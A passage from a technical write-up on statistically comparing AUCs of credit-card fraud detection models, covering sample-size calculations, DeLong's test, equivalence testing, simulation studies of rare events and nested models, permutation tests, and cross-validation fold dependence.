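| 500 | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Multiplying any entry by 0.7 gives the smallest observed AUC difference that would be significant. The largest entries are rough, because two AUCs that far apart do not have equal standard errors. At an AUC of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.5, the entry for 50 frauds is 0.060, but an AUC of 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05.

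Halving the gap between two AUCs quadruples the number of frauds needed to detect it. Emir and colleagues found the same pattern for medical tests with equal numbers of patients in each class. When the two tests' scores had a correlation of 0.8, distinguishing an AUC of 0.80 from one of 0.82 required 909 patients per class, while distinguishing 0.80 from 0.84 required 225. A gap is also easier to detect between good models than between mediocre ones, as the right half of the table shows.

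Correlation can matter as much as the number of frauds. These are the numbers needed to detect a gap of 0.005 at an AUC of 0.95:

| Correlation between the AUCs | Frauds needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14,500 |
| 0.5 | 7,300 |
| 0.8 | 2,900 |
| 0.95 | 730 |
| 0.99 | 150 |

Two unrelated algorithms trained on different data might be near the top of this table. A model and a slightly retuned copy would be near the bottom, because they rank almost every fraud the same way, so the difference between their AUCs varies little from sample to sample.

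### How far to trust the formula

The formula is an approximation, and it is less accurate for fraud data than for balanced medical studies. Hanley and McNeil found that exponential, normal and gamma distributions gave similar standard errors, but the choice of distribution matters more when there are few frauds and many legitimate transactions. At an AUC of 0.95, replacing the exponential distributions with two normal distributions of equal spread lowers the constant from 0.0231 to 0.0097. This reduces the standard error with 98 frauds from 0.0154 to 0.0099, and the number of frauds needed to detect an AUC difference of 0.005 from 2,900 to 1,200.

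At an AUC of 0.95, the exponential assumption gives fraud scores 19 times the spread of legitimate scores. Most frauds score well above the legitimate transactions, but a few rank low among them, and the AUC depends heavily on how many of those few the test set happens to contain. Under the normal assumption, with equal spreads, fewer frauds rank that low. The constant is largest, at A(1 − A), for a model that ranks each fraud either above every legitimate transaction or below all of them. Detecting the gap of 0.005 would then take about 6,000 frauds.

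Like DeLong's test, the calculation assumes that cases are independent and that the estimated AUC is approximately normally distributed. Cases are not independent when the same customer appears more than once. In Hanley and McNeil's simulations, the distribution of the estimated AUC became more skewed towards 0.5 as the true AUC approached 1.

Hanley and McNeil's formula agrees well with simulation when AUCs are moderate and classes are balanced. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) tested the rule of thumb that a study needs at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. For a model with an AUC of about 0.74, the 95% interval had an average width of 0.14 with 100 patients in each class and 0.09 with 200. The formula gives 0.14 and 0.10. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 took at least 700 patients in each class. The rule of thumb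 applies to the AUC of one model, and comparing two similar models usually takes many more cases.

A team that already has scores from both models on some labelled data does not need to assume a distribution or guess a correlation. It can use D, the variance of the differences between the two models' placement values for the frauds. With plentiful legitimate transactions,

m = D × (2.80/gap)².

In the earlier nine-transaction example, D is 0.0633. If that value were accurate, detecting a true gap of 0.05 would take about 200 frauds, but it is very uncertain because it is estimated from four frauds.

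### Planning by simulation with powerROC

Grolleau and colleagues built powerROC, a free web tool that estimates sample sizes by simulating the planned study. Of the four programs they compared, only powerROC and pROC account for two models scoring the same cases.

- **One model.** The user enters the expected AUC, the share of positives and the desired width of the 95% interval. The tool raises the sample size until the interval is narrow enough, and its developers recommend a width of 0.1 or less.

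- **Two models with pilot data.** The user uploads a file with the true labels and both models' scores. The tool draws many datasets of the planned size from those rows, with replacement, and runs DeLong's test on each. The share of p-values below 0.05 is the estimated power. Weighted sampling lets the user change the share of positives.

- **Two models without pilot data.** The user describes the expected scores of positives and negatives through their averages, their variances and the correlation between the models. The tool draws simulated scores from normal distributions with those properties and then runs the same test. Its default correlation is 0.9.

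The developers' example compares two models that predict deaths in intensive care, with an assumed death rate of 20%. In the pilot data, the newer model had an AUC of 0.82 and the older one 0.80. From these data, the tool calculated that 80% power would require 590 patients, of whom about 110 would die. Without pilot data, and with expected AUCs of 0.81 and 0.78, it calculated a sample size of 770 patients, of whom 154 would die.

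The first of these recommendations is optimistic for a gap of 0.02. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, 110 deaths would be enough only if the two AUCs had a correlation of about 0.96. Rounding may explain part of the discrepancy, since AUCs that round to 0.82 and 0.80 can differ by almost 0.03. Resampling also treats the gap in the pilot data as the true gap. If chance inflated that gap, the planned study will be too small, so it is worth repeating the calculation with a smaller one.

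The one-model module calls for caution when frauds are rare, because its variance formula, from the statistician Robert Newcombe, replaces both class sizes in part of the calculation with their average. At an AUC of 0.95 with very few positives, the standard error is 26% lower than with Hanley and McNeil's formula, and the recommended number of frauds is 45% lower. The two-model modules do not use Newcombe's formula.

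### How many frauds the public datasets contain

Some public fraud datasets are much larger than the European one. The IEEE-CIS dataset contains real online card payments from the payment company Vesta. *Privacy-Preserving Credit Card Fraud Detection using Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) reports 20,663 frauds in its 590,540 transactions. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) split the same data by time and tested on the last fifth, which had 4,064 frauds. Wu also used Sparkov, a simulated card dataset, with 2,145 frauds among 555,719 test transactions.

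*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduced Bank Account Fraud, a suite of six datasets, each with a million applications to open a bank account. A generative model trained on a real bank's records produced the applications. In the base dataset, the fraud rate is 0.9% in an age group that makes up 77% of applicants and 1.8% in the rest, which implies about 11,000 frauds. The data cover eight months, and the last two serve as the test set. Based on the paper's monthly figures, the test set should contain between 2,000 and 4,500 frauds.

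How researchers split a dataset can matter more than its size. In *FDB*, Grover, Li and colleagues (2022) assembled nine public datasets into a benchmark with standard test sets. They kept only the last 5% of IEEE-CIS for testing, which leaves about 1,000 frauds if the fraud rate is steady. They randomly sampled 20,000 transactions from the Sparkov test set, which would keep only about 77 of its 2,145 frauds. Keeping all the frauds and sampling only the legitimate transactions would have made the standard error about five times smaller for the same amount of computation.

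The last column of the table gives the smallest true AUC difference that each test set could detect with 80% power at an AUC of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.8.

| Test set | Frauds | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sparkov, cut to 20,000 transactions | about 77 | 0.031 |
| European cards, benchmark split | about 80 | 0.030 |
| European cards, 20% split | 98 | 0.027 |
| IEEE-CIS, last 5% | about 1,000 | 0.009 |
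| Sparkov, full test set | 2,145 | 0.006 |
| Bank Account Fraud, last two months | 2,000 to 4,500 | 0.004 to 0.006 |
| IEEE-CIS, last 20% | 4,064 | 0.004 |

Grover and colleagues compared five automated tools for building models. On the European data, the tools' AUCs ranged from 0.985 to 0.992. The results table puts the highest AUC in bold and gives no confidence intervals, although the text describes the tools as equivalent on this dataset. With about 80 frauds, an AUC of 0.99 has a standard error of about 0.008 by Hanley and McNeil's formula, which is larger than the full range of 0.007. The difference between the best and worst tools would be significant only if their AUCs had a correlation of about 0.9 or more. On IEEE-CIS, the AUCs ranged from 0.855 to 0.940, a difference that would be significant at any plausible correlation. The two best tools there differed by only 0.002, which about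 1,000 frauds would not normally be enough to detect.

### Significant but too small to matter

With thousands of frauds, even a very small AUC difference can be significant. On the 4,064 test frauds of IEEE-CIS, two models with AUCs near 0.95 and a correlation of 0.99 would differ significantly if their AUCs were only 0.0007 apart. Such a result would be good evidence that one model ranks cases slightly better, but the p-value would not show whether the improvement justifies replacing a bank's current model.

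Wu had this problem on the Sparkov dataset when comparing ways of giving frauds extra weight in training. The comparison used average precision, which summarizes the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent as the model catches more of the fraud. Weighting frauds by the amount stolen, instead of equally, raised average precision by 0.002, with a 95% interval from 0.0002 to 0.004. The interval excludes zero, but the difference was not significant after correcting for twelve contrasts (adjusted p = 0.20). Wu also judged the gain too small to matter to the staff who review alerts.

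A result on IEEE-CIS remained significant after the correction but was of little use. Among the 1% of transactions with the highest scores, weighting by amount captured 2 percentage points more of the stolen money than equal weighting did (adjusted p = 0.032). However, a model with no extra weighting captured at least as much as either, so the significant gain was over a poor baseline.

On the same data, Wu also multiplied the unweighted model's scores by the transaction amounts and re-ranked the transactions. The top 1% of transactions then contained 38% of the stolen money, up from 19%, but average precision fell from 0.55 to 0.31. Testing the AUC or average precision can't determine which ranking a bank should use. A bank that cares mainly about money lost might prefer the second, although far more of the money it flagged belonged to honest customers.

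Switching to another measure may still help a team that has few frauds. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, used simulations to compare how well different measures distinguish models of similar quality, given each measure's noise. The AUC generally did better than the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision. The exception was good models of rare outcomes, as in most fraud detection. The comparison depends on how models improve, and Beam's simulations mostly assumed that a better model adds the same amount to every positive's score.

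### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

A non-significant result from 98 frauds is weak evidence that two models are equal. But if a study has adequate power to detect a difference of a stated size and finds no significant difference, Hanley and McNeil considered it reasonable to conclude that a difference of that size does not exist. Non-inferiority and equivalence tests formalize this idea by presuming a difference that large and requiring the data to rule it out.

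Suppose model B is cheaper to run, and the bank would accept it if its AUC were no more than 0.005 below model A's, a limit called the margin. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that model B is worse by the margin or more. The bank rejects it if the whole 95% confidence interval for B's AUC minus A's lies above −0.005. An equivalence test checks whether the models differ by less than the margin in either direction. The usual method is two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level, which amounts to checking that the 90% interval lies between −0.005 and 0.005.

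A comparison can show both a significant difference and equivalence, or neither. The table shows three hypothetical results at an AUC of 0.95 with an equivalence margin of 0.005.

| Frauds | Correlation | Observed gap | p-value | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.61 | −0.011 to 0.021 | No difference shown, no equivalence shown |
| 4,064 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.003 to 0.007 | Different, equivalence not shown |
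| 4,064 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0004 to 0.0016 | Different, but equivalent for the bank's purposes |

The team has to fix the margin before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose one just wide enough to contain the interval. The margin should depend on what a loss of accuracy would cost, and no single figure suits every bank. Jesus and colleagues note that a drop of a few percentage points in performance often means millions in fraud losses. They measure performance by the share of fraud caught when the model flags 5% of legitimate applicants, and a bank could set its margin on that scale instead of on the AUC.

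Showing that two models are equivalent takes about as many frauds as showing that they differ. If both true AUCs are 0.95 and their estimates have a correlation of 0.8, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.005 needs about 3,200 frauds for 80% power. A non-inferiority test with the same margin needs 2,900, or about 1,500 if model B's true AUC is higher by 0.002. With the 98 frauds in the European test set, even two models with the same observed AUC would pass an equivalence test only if the margin were wider than 0.016.

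*Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) gives a sample size formula for comparing two correlated AUCs. The user chooses a lower bound for the difference in AUC, d, and a probability. The formula returns the sample size at which the lower end of the 95% interval for d will exceed the bound with that probability. A bound of −0.005 tests for non-inferiority, and a bound of zero tests whether the new model is better. The method builds the interval on the scale log((1 + d)/(1 − d)) so that the interval for d stays between −1 and 1.

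## Simulations on a single test set: few positive cases and nested models

The sample-size calculations rely on DeLong's standard error being accurate and on the difference between two AUCs being roughly normally distributed. Simulations can check both assumptions because the true AUCs are known. DeLong's test needs care when the test set has very few frauds or when one model is the other plus an extra predictor.

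### Few events or rare events

Adhikari, Normand and colleagues (2021) warned in *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes* that the AUC can mislead when positives are rare. They found that a model with a high AUC may catch very few positives at the threshold that maximizes accuracy. If 1% of cases are positive, flagging nobody is 99% accurate, so the most accurate threshold flags almost nobody. This is a reason to choose thresholds differently, but it doesn't show whether the AUC estimate itself becomes unreliable or, if it does, whether the cause is the low rate of positives or their small number.

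Minus (2023), in *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting*, a master's thesis in biostatistics, separated the two explanations. The data were health records of 3.08 million patients, with 149 predictors and a suicide-related event in 0.92% of cases. (The thesis calls the event suicide death. The journal version, *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025), calls it suicide attempt, which fits the rate better.) Minus drew training sets of five sizes from these records at three event rates, so that the same number of events occurred at different rates:

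| Training cases | Events at a rate of 0.46% | Events at 0.92% | Events at 1.84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 23 | 46 | 92 |
| 10,000 | 46 | 92 | 184 |
| 50,000 | 230 | 460 | 919 |
| 100,000 | 460 | 919 | 1,837 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,591 | 9,181 | not run |

In each repetition, Minus estimated a model's AUC by cross-validation on the training set (holding out one part of the data at a time) and built a bootstrap 95% interval around the estimate. Minus then refitted the model on the whole training set and measured its AUC on a million other patients. The study covered logistic regression, ridge regression (which shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting) and random forests, with 500 or 1,000 repetitions for each of 84 settings.

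The quality of the estimates depended on the number of events, and the event rate made no systematic difference. For example, 50,000 cases at a rate of 0.92% and 100,000 cases at 0.46% both contain 460 events, and their intervals contained the test AUC about equally often. With fewer than 200 events, the estimate differed from the test AUC by more than 0.1 in many repetitions, although the typical difference had fallen to about 0.03 or less by 184 events. Above roughly 1,000 events, the bias (the average error) was very close to zero for all three algorithms.

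For ridge regression and random forests, nominal 95% intervals contained the test AUC about 90% to 95% of the time with between 184 and 1,837 events. Coverage for logistic regression was consistently above 90% only at 919 and 1,837 events. With a million training cases, coverage fell to between 80% and 85%. Much of this drop came from noise in the test AUC, which had a standard deviation of about 0.0016 across test sets of a million patients, while the intervals were only about 0.01 wide. Allowing for this noise brought coverage closer to 95%.

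The figure of 1,000 events is therefore a guide to when one model's cross-validated AUC has negligible bias, but 1,000 frauds may not be enough to compare two similar models. With 919 events, the intervals were about 0.03 wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.008. If two AUCs each had that standard error and their correlation was 0.8, they would have to differ by about 0.01 for the difference to be significant.

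When a fraud team compares two frozen models on a fresh test set, each estimated AUC is correct on average however few frauds the set contains, but its variance is a problem. Some other measures do depend on the event rate. In Minus's simulations, the share of flagged cases that were true events varied with the event rate even in large samples, so a bank cannot compare that share across test sets with different fraud rates.

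### A handful of frauds can decide the test

Chen and colleagues simulated DeLong's test with fixed models. Their simulations included test sets with only 50 cases per class, true AUCs from 0.50 to 0.86, and pairs of models whose scores were either uncorrelated or correlated at 0.6. The test result was significant in 4.4% to 5.4% of repetitions, and the rate was lowest at the highest AUC with correlated scores.

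AUCs are harder to compare when they are near 1. Two near-perfect models both rank most frauds above almost every legitimate transaction, so most differences in placement values are close to zero. The difference in AUC then depends on the few frauds that one model ranks much higher than the other does.

An idealized case shows how the normal approximation can fail. Take 98 frauds, as in a 20% split of the European card data, and suppose the models rank the many legitimate transactions alike. They also agree on all but k frauds, and on each of these disputed frauds their placement values differ by the same amount. If all k favour model B, the amount cancels and DeLong's statistic is

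z = √(k(m − 1)/(m − k)).

With four disputed frauds, z is 2.03 and p is 0.042, so the difference in favour of model B is significant at the 5% level. But if the models are equally good, each disputed fraud is as likely to favour A as B, so all four would favour the same model 12.5% of the time.

| Disputed frauds | DeLong's p-value if all favour one model | Exact p-value | How often DeLong's test declares a difference between equally good models |
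|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.250 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.125 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.063 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 7.0% |

The type I error rate jumps between too high and too low. In real data, the two models' placement values differ by unequal amounts across the disputed frauds, which smooths these jumps, but a p-value just under 0.05 still means little if it depends on four or five frauds. A team can check this by listing the frauds with the largest differences in placement value. In the exact calculation, p cannot fall below 0.05 with fewer than six disputed frauds, and with exactly six, all must favour the same model.

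### The paired bootstrap and permutation tests

The paired bootstrap, stratified by class, tests the same null hypothesis as DeLong's test. Each bootstrap sample keeps both models' scores for each case together, because sampling separately for each model would discard the covariance. The team can use the standard deviation of the bootstrapped AUC differences in a z test, or take the middle 95% of the differences as a confidence interval. In Minus's single-model simulations, intervals based on the standard deviation had similar coverage to those based on the middle 95%.

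In large test sets, the bootstrap and DeLong's method give almost the same standard error, so their type I error rates and power are similar. The bootstrap does not solve the problem of few disputed frauds. In the example with four disputed frauds, no redraw can favour model A, because the test set contains no fraud that A ranks higher than B does. About 1.7% of redraws omit all four and give a gap of zero, and the rest favour B. The middle 95% of gaps therefore excludes zero, so B is also significantly better under the bootstrap.

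Permutation tests compare the observed AUC gap with the gaps that would arise if the models' labels were interchangeable. The test that Bandos, Rockette and Gur published in 2005 first converts each model's scores to ranks, so that both are on the same scale. It then swaps the two models' ranks for a random selection of cases and recomputes the gap. The p-value is the share of all possible swaps that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. With the four disputed frauds, that share is 0.125, the same as in the coin-toss calculation.

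The null hypothesis here is exchangeability, meaning that swapping the models' ranks for any case would leave the joint distribution of the ranks unchanged. This is stricter than equal AUCs, because two models with crossing ROC curves can have equal areas without being exchangeable. In that case, the exact guarantee on the type I error rate no longer holds. In simulations by Bandos and colleagues, the test had more power than the standard nonparametric comparison of AUCs in small samples typical of diagnostic imaging. They supplied a normal approximation for large samples because each additional case doubles the number of possible combinations of swaps.

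Venkatraman and Begg's test of whether two ROC curves are identical also swaps ranks between models. For each k, it flags the k highest-ranked cases under each model and counts each model's mistakes. The statistic is the sum, over all k, of the absolute difference between the two counts. Two curves that cross can have equal areas and still produce a large total.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Type I error rate | Power compared with DeLong's test |
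|---|---|---|---|
| DeLong's test | Equal AUCs | Near 5%, unless few cases separate the models | |
| Paired bootstrap | Equal AUCs | Similar to DeLong's | Similar |
| Bandos and colleagues | Exchangeable ranks, which implies equal AUCs | At most 5% for exchangeable models | Higher in small imaging studies |
| Venkatraman and Begg | Identical curves | About 5% for exchangeable models | Higher for crossing curves, often lower if one curve is above the other throughout |

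Of the two permutation tests, the one by Bandos and colleagues is more useful for a fraud team that has few fraud cases and wants to compare AUCs. Venkatraman and Begg's test could give a significant result because the curves differ at thresholds the bank would never use.

### Why a useless extra predictor defeats the test

Medical researchers often fit a regression with established risk factors, then add a new factor and test whether the AUC rises. In *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) collected examples in which the regression and the AUC comparison gave different results. In one prostate cancer study, body mass index was a significant predictor (p = 0.001), but the rise in AUC from 0.718 to 0.725 was not significant (p = 0.6).

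Vickers and colleagues investigated the disagreement by simulation. They generated 500 patients at a time, half with the disease (the table's caption gives 20%, but the text and appendix give 50%). Each patient had an old and a new predictor, both normally distributed. They fitted one logistic regression with the old predictor and another with both, then compared the AUCs on the same 500 patients. They also tested the new predictor's coefficient with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the two regressions fit, and a Wald test, which divides the coefficient by its standard error. They repeated this 2,000 times for each setting.

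The table gives the results for uncorrelated predictors. The AUCs are the true values for the best use of each set of predictors, calculated from the simulation's settings.

| True AUC, old predictor alone | True AUC, both predictors | Likelihood-ratio test rejects | Wald test rejects | DeLong's test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.584 | 0.584 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
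| 0.500 | 0.584 | 90.8% | 90.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.584 | 0.618 | 90.5% | 90.3% | 35.9% |

In the first two rows, the new predictor is useless and a correct test would reject 5% of the time. DeLong's test rejected at most 0.6% of the time across all the null settings in the main table, and it also missed many useful predictors. The new predictor is equally strong in the last two rows, but it adds 0.084 to the AUC in one and 0.034 in the other. This helps explain why DeLong's test lost power as the old predictor improved, while the regression tests did not.

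Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011), in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, traced the failure to two causes. The first is that the regression fits the sign of the new coefficient to the sample. A useless predictor gets a positive coefficient if it happens to be higher among the positives and a negative one if it happens to be lower, so the AUC on those data usually rises either way. DeLong's test assumes that a useless predictor lowers the AUC half the time, but in these simulations it did so only about 20% of the time.

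The second cause is that DeLong's variance formula assumes patients' scores are independent. The fitted coefficients depend on every patient in the sample, so the scores are correlated. In one setting, two patients' scores from the smaller model had a correlation of 0.50 across samples.

In that setting, DeLong's statistic had a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.23, instead of 0 and 1. A normal variable with that mean and variance would exceed 1.96 only about once in 2,400 samples. The test typically rejected about once in 5,000 simulations.

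More data do not help, because the AUC gap and its standard error shrink at the same rate. With N cases, the coefficient of a useless predictor is typically about 1/√N from zero. The two models' placement values for each case then differ by an amount of that order, and averaging over N cases gives a standard error of order 1/N. The gap is also of order 1/N, because the coefficients are close to the values that maximize the AUC, where small changes in them have only a second-order effect. The ratio of the gap to its standard error therefore does not converge to a standard normal distribution. In the simulations by Seshan and colleagues, doubling the sample from 250 to 500 patients left the type I error rate close to zero.

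In 2012, Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino also reported simulations in which the test was far too conservative for nested models. According to *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma*, they attributed this to a degenerate null distribution. This means that the leading, normally distributed part of the AUC difference vanishes, leaving only smaller terms with a different shape.

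Replacing DeLong's standard error with a bootstrap one does not solve this problem. *Evaluation of an optimal receiver operating characteristic procedure* examined a z test that used a bootstrap standard error to compare sets of genetic markers. The method fitted each set to maximize its AUC, so a set that contained all the markers of another could never have a lower AUC. The z statistic was therefore always positive, and p-values from a standard normal distribution were wrong.

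The problem can also affect models that are not nested. Seshan and colleagues compared two regressions that shared one predictor and differed in the second. When both second predictors were useless, DeLong's test almost never rejected the null hypothesis. When each had an AUC of 0.584 on its own, the test rejected it 3% to 6% of the time.

### Fixed models on independent data

Chen and colleagues replied that these simulations misuse DeLong's test by refitting the models in every repetition and testing them on their own training data. The disagreement is partly about which null hypothesis matters. The null hypothesis of the regression tests is that the new predictor carries no information beyond the old ones. If it does carry some, an ideal model with unlimited training data would have a higher AUC with the new predictor than without it. The null hypothesis of DeLong's test is that two particular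 trained models have the same true AUC.

When the new predictor is useless, the first null hypothesis is true but the second is usually false. The fitted model gives the useless predictor some weight by chance, which adds noise to the ranking and lowers the true AUC. Seshan and colleagues tested this by fitting the models on one sample and comparing them on another. The table shows how often DeLong's test was significant when the new predictor was useless.

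| Training cases | Test cases | Old predictor also useless | Old predictor informative (AUC 0.584) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 4% to 5% | 6% to 7% |
| 500 | 500 | 5% | 7% to 9% |
| 10,000 | 250 | 4% to 5% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 2% to 3% |

Seshan and colleagues concluded that the test is invalid even on separate data, because rejection rates such as 9% and 2% differ from the 5% expected when the new predictor is useless. But a rate above 5% is not an error if the hypothesis being tested is that the two trained models are equally good. With 500 training cases, the weight that a useless predictor typically gets by chance lowers the true AUC from 0.584 to about 0.581, so the smaller model is better and the test sometimes detects this.

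With 10,000 training cases, the loss is only about 0.0002 and the two models rank cases almost identically. DeLong's slight overestimate of the variance then matters more, which probably explains the rates of 2% to 3%. The test is conservative here, but much less so than on the training data.

The regression tests can also reject too often when a model has many predictors and there are few cases. Chen and colleagues simulated a regression with 15 existing predictors and one useless new one. With 30 positives and 60 negatives, the likelihood-ratio test rejected 10.3% of the time and the Wald test 7.8%. With 480 cases in each class, both rates were close to 5%. An F test, which is designed for normally distributed predictors, had the correct rate at every sample size because the simulated predictors were normal. Vickers and colleagues had found rates close to 5% with 500 patients and only two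 predictors. Fraud teams often have many features and few frauds, so these tests may reject too often on their data.

Both sides agree that nobody should run DeLong's test on the data used to fit the models, but they differ on whether to use more than one test. Vickers and colleagues objected that requiring both a significant coefficient and a significant AUC gain tests the same idea twice and reduces power. Chen and colleagues thought a second test could be useful early in a project, since a disagreement between the tests might reveal a misapplied method or a violated assumption.

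### Remedies for nested models

The simplest remedy for a nested logistic regression is to test the new predictor's coefficient instead of comparing AUCs. Seshan and colleagues also devised a permutation test that makes the AUC comparison valid on the training data. It splits the new predictor into a part the old predictors explain and a remainder, shuffles the remainder among the observations, refits both models and recomputes DeLong's statistic. Repeating this many times gives the correct null distribution.

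The permutation test had a type I error rate of 4% to 6%. In one setting with a useful predictor and 500 patients, its power was 57%, compared with 59% for the Wald test and 18% for the standard DeLong test. Seshan and colleagues saw no particular advantage in it, since the Wald test is simpler. *A Permutation Test Approach to Provide Exact Inference for Incremental Gain* (Saha-Chaudhuri, Cheung and Katki, 2020) also reported a permutation test with type I error and power comparable to those of the regression tests.

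A significant coefficient does not measure how much the AUC has improved. In *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve*, Heller, Seshan and colleagues derived a test and a confidence interval for the improvement. They chose the coefficients that maximize the AUC instead of the usual likelihood. A larger model fitted this way cannot have a lower AUC on its training data than the smaller model nested in it, unless the numerical search fails.

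If none of the q added predictors is useful, then in large samples

2N × (AUC of larger model − AUC of smaller model) ≈ λ₁χ²₁ + … + λqχ²q.

N is the total number of cases, each χ² is the square of an independent standard normal variable, and the weights λ come from the data. The gap is multiplied by N instead of √N because it shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A program can simulate the right-hand side by drawing random normal values, squaring them and adding them up, each multiplied by its weight.

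If at least one new predictor is useful, the AUC gap is approximately normally distributed in large samples, but a small gap has a skewed distribution and a variance that grows with the gap. Heller and colleagues therefore compute a confidence interval for the square root of the gap, set the lower endpoint to zero if it is negative, and square both endpoints.

In simulations with 500 cases, half of them positive, the test's type I error rate was between 3.9% and 5.6%. It usually had less power than the Wald test, and in the worst setting its power was 28%, compared with 52% for the Wald test. For small gains, the new square-root interval was clearly better than the usual symmetric one. When the true gain was 0.005 over an AUC of 0.70, the symmetric 95% interval contained it 86% of the time and the square-root interval 96%. For a gain of 0.05, the two were almost equally accurate.

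Heller and colleagues applied the method to 206 patients with growths in the pancreas. Adding recent weight loss raised the AUC from 0.794 to 0.813 (p = 0.001), and the interval for the gain ran from 0.0008 to 0.052. Weight loss was informative, but the lower end of the interval was too close to zero to show that adding weight loss would help surgeons choose whom to operate on.

Demler and colleagues proposed a simpler procedure, which is to test whether the new predictor is associated with the outcome and, if the association is significant, estimate the AUC gain with a confidence interval, which can be DeLong's. The endometrial cancer study followed this advice for six blood-count indices, using the likelihood-ratio test as its main test and DeLong's interval to describe how large any gain could be. None of the indices was significant, and the study called its intervals approximate because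 Demler and colleagues had not checked the coverage of such intervals for useless predictors. In Heller and colleagues' simulations, symmetric intervals were also too narrow when the real gain was small.

### Adding one feature to a fraud model

Suppose the fraud team's model has an AUC of 0.95 and the team considers adding a feature, such as the time since the cardholder last changed address. Suppose also that the feature averages 0.2 standard deviations higher for frauds, that it is unrelated to the existing score within each class, and that both are normally distributed. The best possible combination of the two then has an AUC of 0.9506, a gain of only 0.0006.

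The two approaches give very different results on the European card data, if about 394 of the 492 frauds are in the training set and 98 in the test set:

| Question | Test | Data | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the feature add any information? | Likelihood-ratio or Wald test in a logistic regression | 394 training frauds | about 98% |
| Does the frozen model with the feature rank new cases better? | DeLong's test | 98 test frauds | about 9% |

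DeLong's test would need about 2,200 fraud cases in the test set to reach 80% power, even if the model used the feature perfectly. A significant coefficient with a non-significant AUC difference is therefore expected here. The feature is informative, but it probably improves ranking too little to justify buying the data if they are expensive.

The team should choose the test based on what it is deciding. To decide whether a feature is worth further research, it can test the coefficient on the training data, as Vickers and colleagues recommend. To decide whether to replace the current model, it should freeze both versions, score a later month of transactions not used to develop either one, and compare their AUCs with DeLong's test and confidence interval, as Chen and colleagues recommend. If the team then changes either model because of the result, it needs a new test set.

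Many fraud models are boosted decision trees, which have no single coefficient to test. The team can instead convert the frozen model's scores on held-out transactions to log-odds and fit a logistic regression with the converted score and the new feature as its only predictors. A likelihood-ratio test then shows whether the feature adds information to the score. The inflated error rates that Chen and colleagues found with 16 predictors are less of a concern with only two. But the team should first check that the log-odds of fraud rise linearly with the converted score. If they do not, a feature that is merely correlated with the score could appear useful because it compensates for the nonlinearity.

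## Simulations with cross-validation, and the tests proposed for choosing between models

A fraud team that retrains its model every month needs to know which training method tends to produce better models, as well as which of two finished models is better. Researchers usually compare methods by cross-validation, which trains and tests each method several times on the same data. DeLong's test and the ordinary paired t-test find significant differences far too often when applied to the results, so statisticians have proposed several replacements.

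### Comparing models and comparing methods

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, used two products to illustrate the distinction between choosing a classifier and choosing a learning algorithm. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells puts one trained classifier inside it, so the company wants the most accurate one. A company that sells an email program with a junk filter supplies a learning algorithm that trains a new filter on each user's mail, so it has to choose the algorithm that usually produces good filters.

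When a team compares two methods, the null hypothesis is that both produce equally good models on average over random training sets of a given size. The team can measure how much results vary with the training cases and random seeds only by training several models with each method.

A team with plenty of data can set aside one test set, divide the remaining cases into several separate training sets, and train both methods on each. An analysis of variance can then separate the effect of the method from the effects of the training set and the test cases. Dietterich credits this design to the DELVE project, which used it for regression problems. A large card processor could do the same with separate batches of transactions.

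If the team can afford to train each method only once, Dietterich recommended McNemar's test, which compares error rates on a single test set. It uses the number of cases that only model A misclassifies, a, and the number that only model B misclassifies, b. The statistic is

(|a − b| − 1)²/(a + b),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level. If model A alone is wrong about 30 transactions and model B alone about 18, the statistic is 121/48 = 2.5, which is not significant. Like DeLong's test, McNemar's test takes no account of variation from training cases, so Dietterich advised using it only when that variation is likely to be small. It also gives a missed fraud the same weight as a false alarm, which suits few banks.

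### Fold dependence

The European card data contain only 492 frauds, too few to divide among several separate training sets, so cross-validation reuses them. In 10-fold cross-validation, the team splits the data into ten parts, called folds. It trains a model on nine folds, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. Each round uses about 443 frauds for training and about 49 for testing. Running both methods on the same folds gives ten differences in AUC, one per fold.

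These ten differences are not independent, a problem called fold dependence. Any two of the training sets have eight of their nine folds in common, and each test fold also belongs to the training sets of the other nine models. If one fold contains an unusual batch of frauds that suits method B, nine of B's ten models will be trained on it. Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds adds more overlap, because test sets from different repetitions also share cases.

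A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are J differences, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

Var(average) = σ²[(1 − ρ)/J + ρ].

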